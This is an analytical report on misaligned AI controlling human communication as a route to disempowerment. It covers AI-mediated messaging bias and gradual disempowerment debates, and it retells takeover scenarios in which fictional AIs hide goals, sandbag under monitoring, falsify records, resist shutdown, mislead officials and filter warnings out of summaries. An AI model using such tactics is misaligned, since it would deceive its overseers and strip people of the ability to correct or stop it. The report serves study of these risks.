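# Control of human communication by misaligned AI as a route to human disempowerment

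## How AI comes between people, and why that could matter for power

Control of human communication is a proposed way that misaligned AI could disempower people without openly seizing power. AI systems already draft, edit, summarise, sort and answer some of the messages people send one another. If those systems handled messages in a biased way, they could affect whom people trust, what people expect others to do, and whether people can act together.

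Disempowerment here means the lasting loss of people's ability to influence the institutions and decisions that govern their lives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes disempowered people as unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". It counts strikes and boycotts among the ways people deliberately steer an economy, and warns that AI could give states so much influence over culture and behaviour that people would find it harder to coordinate.

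The argument has a gradual version and a fast one. In the gradual version, people lose influence over culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step. In the fast version, a misaligned AI misinforms or cuts off the people who could still stop it, and the result is an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain control that people can no longer reverse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes people passively ceding control from AI systems actively undermining it, and holds that present systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption.

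### What an AI intermediary can do

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) gives the usual definition of the term: communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on someone's behalf, in pursuit of some goal. The paper deliberately leaves out news feeds and email filters, on the grounds that including them would make the definition too broad to guide research. *IMAGINE* (2022), a later model of the field, criticizes this definition for covering how messages are made but not how people receive them.

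The objection is strong when the question is about power, because a message placed at the bottom of an inbox can matter as much as one that an assistant rewrote. The wider sense of "AI-mediated communication" is therefore more useful. It means communication between people in which an AI system changes, adds to or produces part of what they send or receive. A system that does this is an AI intermediary.

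Most of what such a system does falls under six tasks. The table covers only the basic case, because products differ in what they show users and some label AI text.

| What the AI does | What the sender can see | What the receiver can see |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a message | The whole text before it goes out | The text, often with no sign that AI wrote it |
| Edits a message | Both versions, if she compares them | The edited version only |
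| Summarises a message | Nothing of the summary | The summary, and the original if she opens it |
| Sorts or filters messages | That she sent hers | The messages near the top, and the rest if she goes looking |
| Explains a message | Nothing of the explanation | The original and the explanation together |
| Replies as a person's agent | The reply, if she checks afterwards | A reply in the name of the person she wrote to |

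When AI drafts or edits a message, the sender has a chance to object to the wording, but she might not use it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical writer who thinks AI "might be a useful tool" in schools. She presses a button to improve her post, gets back a version that begins "Let's embrace", and publishes it because it reads better. LinkedIn offered such a feature for more than two years before dropping it. The receiver is in a worse position than the sender. Hancock and colleagues noted in 2020 that AI involvement commonly went undisclosed, so the receiver presumably took the words for the sender's own.

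A receiver can check an AI's summary or explanation against the original message, but the sender doesn't know what it left out. When AI sorts messages, both sides find it hard to check the result. A sender who gets no answer can't tell whether the AI buried the message or the receiver ignored it. When an AI agent handles messages, a person's control depends largely on what Hancock and colleagues call autonomy, the degree to which the AI works on messages without supervision. Someone who picks one of three suggested replies keeps a good deal of control, while someone whose agent conducts a whole correspondence may learn only later what she agreed to.

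Hiding who a message came from can also protect people. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a system in which an AI paraphrases an objection from a member in the minority and posts it as its own, so that the group cannot trace it to her. The same design would also let someone put words into a discussion without being held responsible for them.

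### Where the steering could come from

Steering means changing what people believe or do together by altering, delaying, withholding or adding messages. It could have three sources, and a single altered email would not be enough to identify which one.

The source that worries AI safety researchers most is a misaligned AI with a goal of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment broadly, as an AI system's tendency to act against human intentions, values or norms, which would cover almost any unwanted tilt. To keep the cases separate, this section calls an AI misaligned only if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the arguments, recounts the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument that a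 model might fake good behaviour during training to win trust and deployment, and seize power later. We can infer from this that such a model would have a reason to interfere when people discuss switching it off. The next source is a concern even for readers who reject that inference.

A directional bias is a consistent shift of messages towards one position, whether or not anyone intended it. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave language models posts on contested subjects and asked them to improve the writing while preserving its voice and meaning. They scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and defined the bias as the edited text's score minus the original's. Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts in favour of abortion, climate change, feminism and two politicians, and against atheism. The sample was balanced between posts from both sides, so if the model only made every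 opinion more emphatic, the shifts should largely cancel out.

The atheism result is odd because the models made statements favourable to atheism when the researchers asked them directly, yet tended to make posts less favourable to it when editing. Across models and topics, the correlation between stated opinion and editing bias was only moderate (0.41). This pattern looks much more like a by-product of training than a plan.

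The remaining source is the people who direct the AI. The social media platform X has a feature in which the Grok model explains other users' posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt it from the published instructions and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. About 35% of Grok's claims about the pro-choice posts supported the post's own stance, compared with a majority of its claims about the pro-life posts. They traced the difference to one of four guidelines, which told the model to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant. X wrote the guideline, but it is unclear whether anyone there intended this effect on abortion posts.

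This report is about misaligned AI and biases that nobody chose. Deliberately directing an AI to control communication is misuse, which the report includes as precedent and comparison because people have long controlled other people's communication and have left records of what they gained by it.

A consistent bias is easier for an investigator to detect than deliberate tampering by a misaligned AI. A bias pushes the same way in every batch of texts, so anyone can measure it by running a few hundred through the system. A misaligned AI could leave nearly everything alone and alter one message in a critical week. An average over several hundred test posts would not reveal that change, and neither would other tests if the system behaved well whenever it was tested, as in Cotra's argument.

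### Why a group needs messages before it can act

Collective action is action that succeeds only if enough people take part, such as a strike, a protest or a joint decision by several companies to shut a system down. Besides wanting the same thing, people need shared information about the plan and enough trust in one another's promises to take a risk on them. They also need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

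A hypothetical strike shows how little interference might stop people from acting together. A warehouse has 200 workers, with 80 on the day shift, 60 on the night shift and 60 drivers. All of them want to strike on Monday, but each will do so only if she expects at least 130 people to walk out, because with fewer the company could keep operating and fire those who left. People within each group talk face to face and know their own group is willing. The groups communicate with each other only by email, and on Friday a representative of each group writes to the other two.

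If all three messages arrive as written, everybody expects 200 and the strike goes ahead. Now put AI intermediaries in between:

- The day-shift representative writes "We are out on Monday". Her assistant suggests "We hope to be able to take part", and she accepts because it sounds friendlier.
- The night-shift representative puts a firm promise at the end of a long message. The summary in his colleagues' inboxes reads "Night shift supports the pay claim".
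- The drivers' message lands in a low-priority folder and surfaces on Monday afternoon.

The day shift can now count on 80 people, and the night shift and the drivers can each count on 60. No group reaches 130, so 200 willing people go to work, even though none of the messages contained a lie.

Partial interference can be worse. Suppose the day shift's promise gets through intact but the other two don't. The night shift and the drivers each add the day shift's 80 to their own 60, expect 140 people, and walk out. The day shift has seen no promise from anyone else and stays in. That leaves 120 people outside the gate, ten short of the number that would have protected them. They knew what the day shift had promised, but not that the day shift had never read their promises. The three groups lacked common knowledge, which a meeting in the canteen would have created because everyone there would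 have heard the promises and seen the others hearing them.

The gap widens when AI mediates both sides of a conversation. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) describes a chat system in which AI adapts the messages for each participant, so each reads a different version of the conversation. The system is meant to help people understand each other, and it may well do that, but two people who have read different texts cannot safely assume that they know the same thing.

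A worker who is promised support has to decide how far to trust the promise. People adjust their trust to the competence and goodwill of sources they can identify, according to research on testimony cited in *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026). An AI assistant makes it less clear who the source is. In an early experiment that Hancock and colleagues report, people whose joint task went badly held their partner less responsible if the conversation had used AI-suggested replies. A strike pledge might be less dependable if workers expected less blame for breaking it. But suggested replies have also increased trust between partners, as *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) recounts, possibly because the suggestions use warmer language. So an AI intermediary might help the three groups get together as easily as it keeps them apart.

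The example is also contrived in that nobody telephones or writes back to ask "are you in or not?". The softened draft differs somewhat from what current assistants produce, too. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had British adults write paragraphs on political questions with and without AI, and had other people rate the results blind. On scales from 0 to 100, AI assistance lowered the anger that readers perceived by 3.7 points and raised perceived hope by 9.1. It also made writers seem more confident (by 7.8 points) and more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5). This suggests that an assistant would make a strike call sound less angry and more hopeful, but no less determined. That change in tone may or may not reduce support for a strike, though Röttger and colleagues name weaker mobilisation around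 real grievances as one possible effect.

### The claim as six premises

For AI intermediaries to disempower people, several things have to be true together.

1. Coverage is high. Coverage is the share of a population's communication that passes through AI intermediaries. The evidence consists of usage surveys, company figures and statistical estimates of how much text AI helped to write. One estimate that Liapis and Panagopoulos cite, up to 24% of the text of corporate press releases in late 2024, is a poor guide to private messages. The fast version of the argument could do with far less, provided the coverage included the few people in a position to respond.

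2. The systems steer. Audits can establish a directional bias, as the one of post editing did. For a misaligned AI with its own goal there are laboratory tests and incident reports, and in both it is hard to tell a goal from a malfunction.

3. Altered messages change what receivers believe or do. Researchers can test this directly, by giving people different versions of a text at random and comparing their reactions.

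4. Group decisions change as a result. Here the evidence is more indirect: mathematical models of opinion and coordination, experiments on small groups, and the history of regimes and plotters who controlled communication. Most research on AI mediation studies partners who are already talking to each other, as *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* points out, and leaves open who then goes on to talk to whom.

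5. Nobody notices in time. Experiments show how often writers correct what an assistant changed. Whether institutions would notice depends partly on shared error, a mistake or bias that several AI systems have in common, so that an AI monitor misses it in the system it checks.

6. People cannot route around the problem. A competing channel is any way of communicating, online or offline, that the AI intermediary in question does not control. The evidence comes from cases in which people lost one channel and organised through another.

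Some of these premises make others less likely to hold. Steering strong enough to change a group's decision is also easier to notice. In the warehouse case, dropping the night shift's promise from a summary changes the decision, but anyone who opens the original will find the promise within a minute. Making every message slightly more cheerful is almost undetectable, but it may change nothing. The argument requires steering that is weak enough to escape notice and strong enough to matter, or a situation in which people discover the steering too late to do anything about it.

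## The gradual argument, in which people lose influence over culture and the state

Steering too weak to decide any one strike or vote could still matter if it continued for decades and nobody had a strong reason to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues describe roughly this situation. They observe that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because none could run without people. Companies needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas needed people to believe them. If AI can fill these roles, people lose a source of influence they never had to fight for, even if no AI system is trying to take it from them.

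### How ideas could stop depending on people

Until now an idea has lasted only if people remembered it and passed it on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limited how harmful an idea could become, because an idea that ruins its believers also loses the people who spread it. A sect that forbids its members to have children, for instance, has to keep finding converts. The limit was loose, since some ideas that led to persecution and ruinous wars lasted for centuries, but even those lasted only because people found them worth repeating.

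AI weakens that requirement at several points. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on AI and social behaviour, covers the processes that make up cultural evolution: variation, in which new ideas appear; transmission, in which they pass between people; and selection, in which some spread and others die out. The printing press mostly changed transmission. AI takes part in all three, since a language model can write a new argument and a recommender system can determine who sees it. The review's example of variation is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which found strategies alien to human players. But Go has a clear winner, and it is much less obvious what an equally alien move in politics would look like or why anyone would adopt it.

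People may then come to experience culture mainly through AI that selects, condenses and interprets it for them. Opting out gets harder as more people opt in, which economists call a network effect. Take a hypothetical parents' association whose 50 members exchange 20 messages a day. Forty of them start using assistants to write their posts, and because posting now takes almost no effort, the 20 messages become 200. The other ten members used to read everything quickly, but now they need two hours every evening. They can either have an assistant summarise the discussion or drop out of it, even though nobody has forced them to use AI or even suggested it.

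In such an environment, an idea could spread because AI systems reproduce it readily, whether or not it benefits people. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with Sydney, the erratic persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People found it fascinating and posted transcripts and commentary, which became available as training data for later models. Those models could then imitate the persona, though nobody had planned for it to spread. The example is weaker evidence that ideas can spread without people, because Sydney spread through readers who found it funny or disturbing and talked about it, as they would with gossip.

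### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people's share of the influence over culture shrinks, although their cultural life may continue and even improve. A reader might have better novels than ever, written by AI for her taste alone, while human writers and critics have little effect on what most people read or believe. In absolute disempowerment, culture harms the people who live in it. They might no longer understand the ideas that govern their society, or AI-made content might exploit their weaknesses so well that they act against their own interests.

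If their disempowerment were relative, the warehouse workers who wanted to strike could still organise a strike, but AI would have written most of what they had ever read about strikes. Absolute disempowerment would mean they could no longer find out whether their colleagues wanted to strike. A rising share of AI-written text would support a claim of relative disempowerment, but establishing absolute disempowerment would require evidence that people had lost an ability they used to have.

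### Why the economy, culture and the state might not check each other

A government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them fairly content. It also depends on officials to carry out its orders. One of the paper's authors stressed in its online discussion that a bureaucracy made of people can do only what people can think of and are willing to do. Replacing these officials with AI would remove that restraint. If the government also had AI that influenced culture, it could make protest harder to organise without the censors and informers that earlier rulers relied on.

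Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may struggle to use one part of society to repair another, for example by passing laws that protect human jobs. In their account, companies that profit from replacing workers have a reason to influence both lawmakers and public opinion, and will have more money to do so the more workers they replace. Each safeguard therefore depends on the others still working. As a description of incentives, this is the most persuasive part of the paper, but it does not establish how fast the feedback would build or that nothing would interrupt it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such accounts tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

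*Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper, treats culture as the start of the loop. People get their values from culture and use them to govern the state, which regulates the economy, so misaligned culture leads to rules that speed up the adoption of AI and damage culture further. As evidence, the paper says that recommendation algorithms radicalised political debate and shifted elections within a decade of their arrival, but the source it cites is from 2014, too early to document most of that decade. The loop could just as well begin with companies cutting their wage bills, and then protecting only culture would not remove the pressure to cut wages.

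One co-author also said he is interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he believes it makes an AI takeover more likely, much as a race between developers does. A population that had already lost the habit and the means of acting together would be easier to overpower.

### Earlier accounts, with and without AI goals

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a slow and a sudden way of losing control in *What failure looks like* (2019). The slow one arises because some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because success can't be measured quickly. AI therefore improves faster at persuading people than at helping them think. In Christiano's scenario, investors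 who want to change the world are surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing that they have. Popular movements demand reform, but their demands are poorly targeted because people have only a vague sense that something has gone wrong.

The same gap could appear in an AI intermediary. If developers trained a writing assistant on how often users accept its suggestions, it would learn to produce sentences that people accept, which don't always say what those people mean. This would happen even if the assistant had no goal of its own.

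Christiano's sudden scenario does involve such goals. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would also score well, because doing so is a good way to get influence. Such systems would be useful and look harmless until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock left people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automation. The systems would then stop cooperating. There might be no visible catastrophe, and military leaders could give an order one day and find that nothing happens. Kulveit and colleagues cited Christiano as holding that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, and a reader correctly objected that this overlooks half of his post.

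Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) shifted attention from individual AI systems to the competition between their owners. Critch tells several versions of a story in which companies that automate their management outcompete those that don't. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and by the time people agree that this "production web" is working against them, they can no longer stop it. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another, with the same result. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because the outcome hardly depends on who carries out which step, and if one company holds back, a rival takes its place.

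Communication matters most in his fastest version. Automated organisations that earn money by arranging deals begin to run anonymous news sites. About three months into the story, the sites leak information about existing companies that makes those companies more willing to do business with the automated ones. The information is true, so a fact-checker would have found nothing wrong with it. Later, almost everyone reads articles that these organisations have picked to show the new economy in a good light, and worried officials cannot agree on a response.

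| Account | What drives the loss of influence | Does it need AI with goals of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI replaces people as workers, officials and carriers of ideas | No |
| Christiano, slow scenario | AI pursues what people can measure instead of what they want | No |
| Christiano, sudden scenario | AI systems seek influence and stop cooperating once people cannot recover | Yes |
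| Critch | Companies and states automate to keep up with their rivals | Disputed |

The dispute over Critch's stories is about whether competition alone could do this. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that his automated companies are misaligned in the ordinary sense, since they plainly don't do what their owners want. Christiano asked why an aligned automated chief executive wouldn't meet with the board and explain where things were heading. Critch answered that the board would have told it to stop holding such meetings because they slowed the company down. Every board would want the others to slow down too, but none would manage to negotiate it. On this view, competition can cut off communication between people and their own AI system while the system is still following instructions.

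### Would an aligned assistant warn its user?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in the discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He argued that if developers could align each AI system with its own user at little extra cost, people would ask their AI how a proposed change would affect them. If it predicted that they would lose power, they would choose something else. AI representatives could also look after people's interests in organisations too complicated for them to follow. Shareholders and politicians would have reason to ask even if they only wanted to keep their own power, so the argument doesn't depend on public spirit or cooperation.

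A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* made the case in terms of corrigibility. He used "corrigible" to mean that an AI works as an extension of its user, so that using it is more like becoming more capable than like handing the job to someone else. In the strike example, such an assistant would have told the day-shift representative that her colleagues might read "we hope to be able to take part" as a no.

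Jan Kulveit replied that mostly companies and states, rather than individuals, develop and deploy AI, and that their interests match those of ordinary people less closely than they seem to. He doubted that any developer was seriously trying to align AI with individual users. He imagined an assistant that tells its user the government needs major reform, says it cannot help because its overseers are on the government's side, and offers mental health advice instead. X's instructions to Grok are a mild existing example, since they were written by the company rather than by the people whose posts Grok explains.

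Even an assistant that served only its user would have to work out what that user wanted. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, proposes a pessimistic "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences will not create it. When a choice has one good consequence and one bad one, the AI can emphasise either one, and the user's preference will change accordingly. This is a serious problem for AI intermediaries because a summary has to leave something out. Alignment with the reader doesn't determine whether the summary of a call to strike should open with the pay rise or the risk of dismissal. An assistant that deliberately nudged the reader towards the wiser choice would still be steering them, even if it meant well.

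The warnings would also have to reach enough people who listened. One commenter reasoned that if only 1% of people took good AI advice, humanity might lose 99% of its influence over the future but keep the rest, which is bad but not total disempowerment. Byrnes pointed out that this reasoning fails for problems that require nearly everyone to take part. If half of the decision-makers let their assistants negotiate a treaty to end a dangerous race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues. The warehouse strike needed 130 of the 200 workers. If only 100 followed a correct warning that the summaries were misleading, they would walk out and lose their jobs.

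A defender of the paper illustrated the argument about competition with a thought experiment. Two teams of people and AI compete for a week, and the one with more power at the end survives. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while those in team B ask for the same on condition that they remain in charge. The defender predicted that team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power. Greenblatt asked why the weaker team had to disappear, and suggested that their real disagreement was over whether staying in charge requires a one-time sacrifice or an ongoing one.

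A small loss that recurs can eventually do more damage than a larger one that happens once. If team B loses 5% of its resources once and then grows as fast as team A, it stays at 95% of A's size. If it falls behind by 1% every week, it is down to 59% of A's size after a year and 7% after five. Checking messages seems to cause the recurring kind of loss, because someone who reads the originals and approves every reply spends time that a rival who delegates saves. Greenblatt would probably answer that people needn't check everything, since he doesn't object to AI making the decisions as long as people determine who gets the proceeds. This is reasonable if the AI is aligned, but people who stop reading the messages lose one way of finding out whether it is.

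Greenblatt and another critic thought that if things went wrong, a few people were more likely than AI to end up with most of the power. The other critic asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to end the arrangement. He also doubted that better-tailored media and AI friends would be enough to deceive everyone about the state of the world, and thought people would probably become more careful once they saw that AI had already brainwashed a tenth of the population. He asked for a simple story in which every step was plausible, and the paper doesn't really have one.

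These objections weaken the claim that all of humanity would lose control more than the claim that most people would. One of the paper's authors conceded that aligning individual AI systems might be enough, and said the main question was how hard it would be to coordinate. People might be fine if coordination is easy, but otherwise they could walk into the trap "with eyes wide open".

### Whether AI could make coordination cheaper

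AI might make it easier for people to coordinate. The research organisation Forethought has sketched tools that include AI that facilitates discussions, negotiates on people's behalf and checks confidentially whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Experiments in which AI mediators helped groups deliberate give the general idea some support, but Forethought's tools are still proposals.

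A tool of this kind could have saved the warehouse strike. Each worker privately pledges to walk out if at least 129 others do the same. The tool keeps the pledges secret until it has 130, then announces the total to everyone at once. Nobody takes a risk before the announcement, and the announcement gives the workers the common knowledge that the three emails did not create.

The same tool would be an AI intermediary with complete coverage of the decision. If it reported 125 pledges when it had 200, there would be no strike, and the workers would probably blame one another. They could guard against a false count by giving each group's representative a copy of the list, but then a single disloyal representative could give the employer all 200 names. Employers could use such tools too, and they have fewer people to coordinate. A participant in the discussion of the paper described the general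 problem as a race between people's ability to find better ways of coordinating and their ability to undermine coordination for selfish reasons. He thought coordination would more likely than not win if everyone's abilities improved at about the same speed. That condition is hard to meet when companies and states can afford better AI than their workers and citizens.

### Attempts to measure the cultural part

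Most of this debate has relied on argument, but researchers have started to look for signs of the process in data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with language models for what it calls situational disempowerment, which concerns a person's position in a particular interaction. Deferring to an AI does not by itself count as situational disempowerment, and need not be a problem. The paper connects such cases to the gradual argument by considering teams of people and AI. People will probably compete with colleagues who use AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If people working with AI are more efficient but their work expresses different values from the work of people without it, important economic and cultural work could drift away from human values while people still do part of it.

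This claim is easier to test than most in the debate, because researchers can compare what people write with and without AI. Conversations with AI assistants are less direct evidence. They can show that an assistant told someone what to think about her sister, but not whether any message reached the sister or whether the wider culture changed. *Who's in Charge?* therefore treats the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe as a more permanent and structural condition.

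*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) discusses how small individual effects might add up. It describes earlier experiments in which large groups invented categories for unfamiliar things. The groups tended to arrive at similar systems even though their members thought quite differently, and a weak bias that many members shared was enough to predict the outcome. These biases were the participants' own. A similar convergence would be plausible if millions of people used assistants with the same slight preference for one way of putting things, but the experiments didn't test that.

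Guilbeault and colleagues also argue that AI is making culture harder to forecast. Language models give researchers a more precise picture than ever of a culture at a given moment, but people now also use them to write, converse and make decisions, which changes the culture being measured. If they are right, researchers will find it hard to tell drift caused by AI from drift that would have happened anyway. A misaligned AI trying to steer a whole culture would also struggle to predict the effects of its changes, so steering a culture deliberately may be harder than causing it to drift unintentionally.

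## The fast argument, in which the people who could respond are misinformed or cut off

If only a few hundred people could stop a misaligned AI, it would need to mislead or isolate only them, rather than steer a whole culture. They would be the engineers who notice that something is wrong, the executives who can switch a system off, and the officials who can order a shutdown. Nobody has observed such a takeover, so people who worry about one have written scenarios that describe step by step how it might happen.

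The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early outline of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises it, researchers build an AI that gets steadily better at improving itself, until it does most of that work alone. The AI then prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and, if it needs to, escaping from human control. It acts openly only after that. Pretending to be nice is a way of controlling what people know, but the outline leaves open whom the AI has to fool and what they would have done otherwise.

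The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of such outcomes, also expects secrecy. According to MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would give nobody cause for concern until it was confident of winning. Any visible action before then would probably be an attempt to cause chaos or distract key people.

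### Where communication matters in the scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) tells a much more detailed story. It has two endings, and communication matters most in the one where the race to build better AI continues. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops an AI researcher called Agent-4 in September 2027 and runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 has goals of its own and hides them. An older model that monitors it finds warning signs. For example, when the monitor adds random noise to Agent-4, Agent-4 does better at some safety research, as if it had been holding back.

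Safety researchers write a memo, and someone leaks it to the *New York Times*. The researchers then ask an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

No messages have been blocked up to this point. The committee heard the warning from the people who wrote it and voted to take the risk. Interference becomes important after the vote. When people ask Agent-4 about its research, it gives needlessly confusing explanations. In November its successor, Agent-5, uses the company's email and chat to learn what evidence would make the committee stop and what would make it more trusting. Impressive-looking evidence that builds trust then arrives quickly, and evidence that would make the committee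 stop never appears.

By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress consult Agent-5 for hours a day, and it plays down arguments against its own interests. AI 2027 describes this as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future, although the AI doesn't kill them until 2030.

The persuasion in this story is deliberately ordinary. The authors think the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and they don't claim that an AI could talk anyone into anything. This makes the story easier to believe, but it also means that the AI's success depends largely on the committee's wish to beat China.

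AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from a different situation, in which OpenBrain has two American rivals, each a month behind. Agent-4 resists being shut down. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, which secretly joins forces with DeepCent's own model. The US government has Agent-4 and a rival model, Elara-3, test each other. Elara-3 is honest and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has tampered with its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down anyway, because it is "more likely than not to be misaligned".

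Agent-4 survives outside the United States. In November it makes itself available to anyone with enough computers and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that the Americans shut it down because it refused to serve American dominance. Over a dozen countries reject an American offer that would have required inspections, and begin using Agent-4. The resulting conflict is not severe enough for the hostile systems to take over, so they bargain with Elara-3 instead. People keep Earth but lose three quarters of the resources in space.

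The table lists the people the AI misleads in the two stories. Each story follows only one course of events, so what these people would have done if they had not been misled is partly inference.

| Scenario | Who is misled or isolated | Channel the AI holds | What they might have done otherwise | Time the AI gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | The Oversight Committee | The evidence that reaches it | Refused Agent-5 more autonomy | About a month, until people have almost no chance left |
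| | Politicians and military leaders | Daily advice, including what colleagues supposedly want | Switched Agent-5 off while they could | More than two years |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | American evaluators | Its own records and its report on its rival | Reached a clear verdict sooner | A few weeks at most |
| | Chinese experts | DeepCent's model, which interprets the American results for them | Deleted Agent-4 instead of freezing it | Long enough to copy itself elsewhere |
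| | Leaders of other countries | Direct messages, chatbots and disguised online accounts | Accepted inspections | About a month |

In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) imagines a world in which AI systems run factories, write most code and monitor one another. People lose control when the monitoring systems turn against them along with the systems being monitored. A system might misinform people by falsifying the records they use to judge it, but the takeover doesn't require interfering with what people write to each other. Controlling human communication is therefore only one possible part of a takeover.

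### Reassurance, delay, division and impersonation

In the scenarios where communication matters, misaligned AIs interfere with it for a few recurring purposes. The most important in *AI 2027* is false reassurance. The committee already thinks things are probably fine, and each further week in which nothing bad happens makes people more trusting. People start to make fun of the safety researchers who predicted disasters.

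A week without trouble is only weak evidence that an AI is safe, because a misaligned AI that is waiting to act would usually cause no trouble either. Suppose an official thinks an AI is equally likely to be safe or waiting. Suppose also that a safe AI never causes trouble, while a waiting one has a 1% chance of giving itself away in any week. After a year without trouble, the official should think it 63% likely that the AI is safe, up from 50%, which is still too low to justify giving it control of the army.

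Delay helps the AI because it works much faster than the people deciding how to respond. For the copies of Agent-4, a year passes every week, so a committee that postpones its decision from one Monday to the next gives the AI a year of thinking time. By mid-2028, the copies of Agent-5 have gone through a century in six months, so the same postponement gives them nearly four years.

Delay benefits the AI only if it keeps running while people deliberate. OpenBrain's safety team asks for Agent-4 to be suspended during further tests, which would have made a long investigation much less dangerous. But the company believes even a short pause could give DeepCent the lead. If AI development were slower or the nearest competitor were years behind, delaying a decision by a week would help the AI much less.

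Division prevents people from responding together. When Agent-4 writes to foreign leaders, it admits that they have reason not to trust it completely but argues that they should trust the United States even less. The argument is clever because their fear of American dominance is partly justified in the story. The warehouse workers in the earlier example all wanted to strike and failed only because they didn't know they agreed. These governments want different things, so restoring honest communication might not be enough to make them cooperate.

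An AI impersonates authority when it gives instructions or makes promises in the name of someone people obey. This is surprisingly rare in the scenarios. Agent-5 tells officials what "Senator X" would supposedly support, and Agent-4 runs tens of thousands of online accounts disguised as people, but neither issues an order in a president's name. Agent-5 has little need to, since the authorities accept nearly everything it recommends.

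Impersonation would be more useful to an AI that nobody trusted yet. For example, engineers preparing to switch it off might get a message in their chief executive's name telling them to wait. The deception would probably fail as soon as one of them called her, so it would work better for a delay of an hour than for one of a year.

### A warning that passes through four summaries

An AI wouldn't have to deceive the person at the top if warnings never reached them. Suppose an engineer reports that a system is sabotaging its tests. An AI summarises her report for her manager, the manager's update for a director, the director's update for the chief executive, and the chief executive's briefing for a government official. If the AI has a 50% chance of keeping the warning in each summary, independently of the others, the chance that it reaches the official is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%.

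If the engineer can also reach the official by a telephone that works half the time and doesn't depend on the summaries, the official misses the warning only if both routes fail. The probability of that is 0.94 × 0.5, or about 47%, so the warning arrives 53% of the time. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the telephone, which would deliver the warning 50% of the time by itself.

| Route | Chance that the warning arrives |
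|---|---|
| Four summaries, each keeping it half the time | 6% |
| Two such summaries | 25% |
| Four summaries, each keeping it 90% of the time | 66% |
| Four summaries at 50%, plus one independent channel at 50% | 53% |

The 50% figures simplify the calculation and don't describe any real product. They illustrate how losses that seem tolerable at one level of a hierarchy add up across several. Even if the summaries at each level kept the warning nine times out of ten, the official would miss about a third of the warnings.

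The assumption of independence matters as much as the percentages. If the summaries failed independently, the engineer would have a 48% chance of getting her report through at least once if she sent it ten times. But if the same model writes all four summaries and consistently treats this kind of report as unimportant, all ten copies will be lost. A misaligned AI that controlled all four summaries could drop the warning every time. A phone call would still get it through half the time, unless the same AI also answered the official's calls.

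An official may receive a warning and not act on it. If the official acts on only one warning in five, the 53% falls to about 11%. OpenBrain's committee would have gained little from an extra channel, because it had already met the researchers. It needed either a reason to believe the researchers or a rule requiring it to stop while the evidence was unclear.

### What a story can be evidence of

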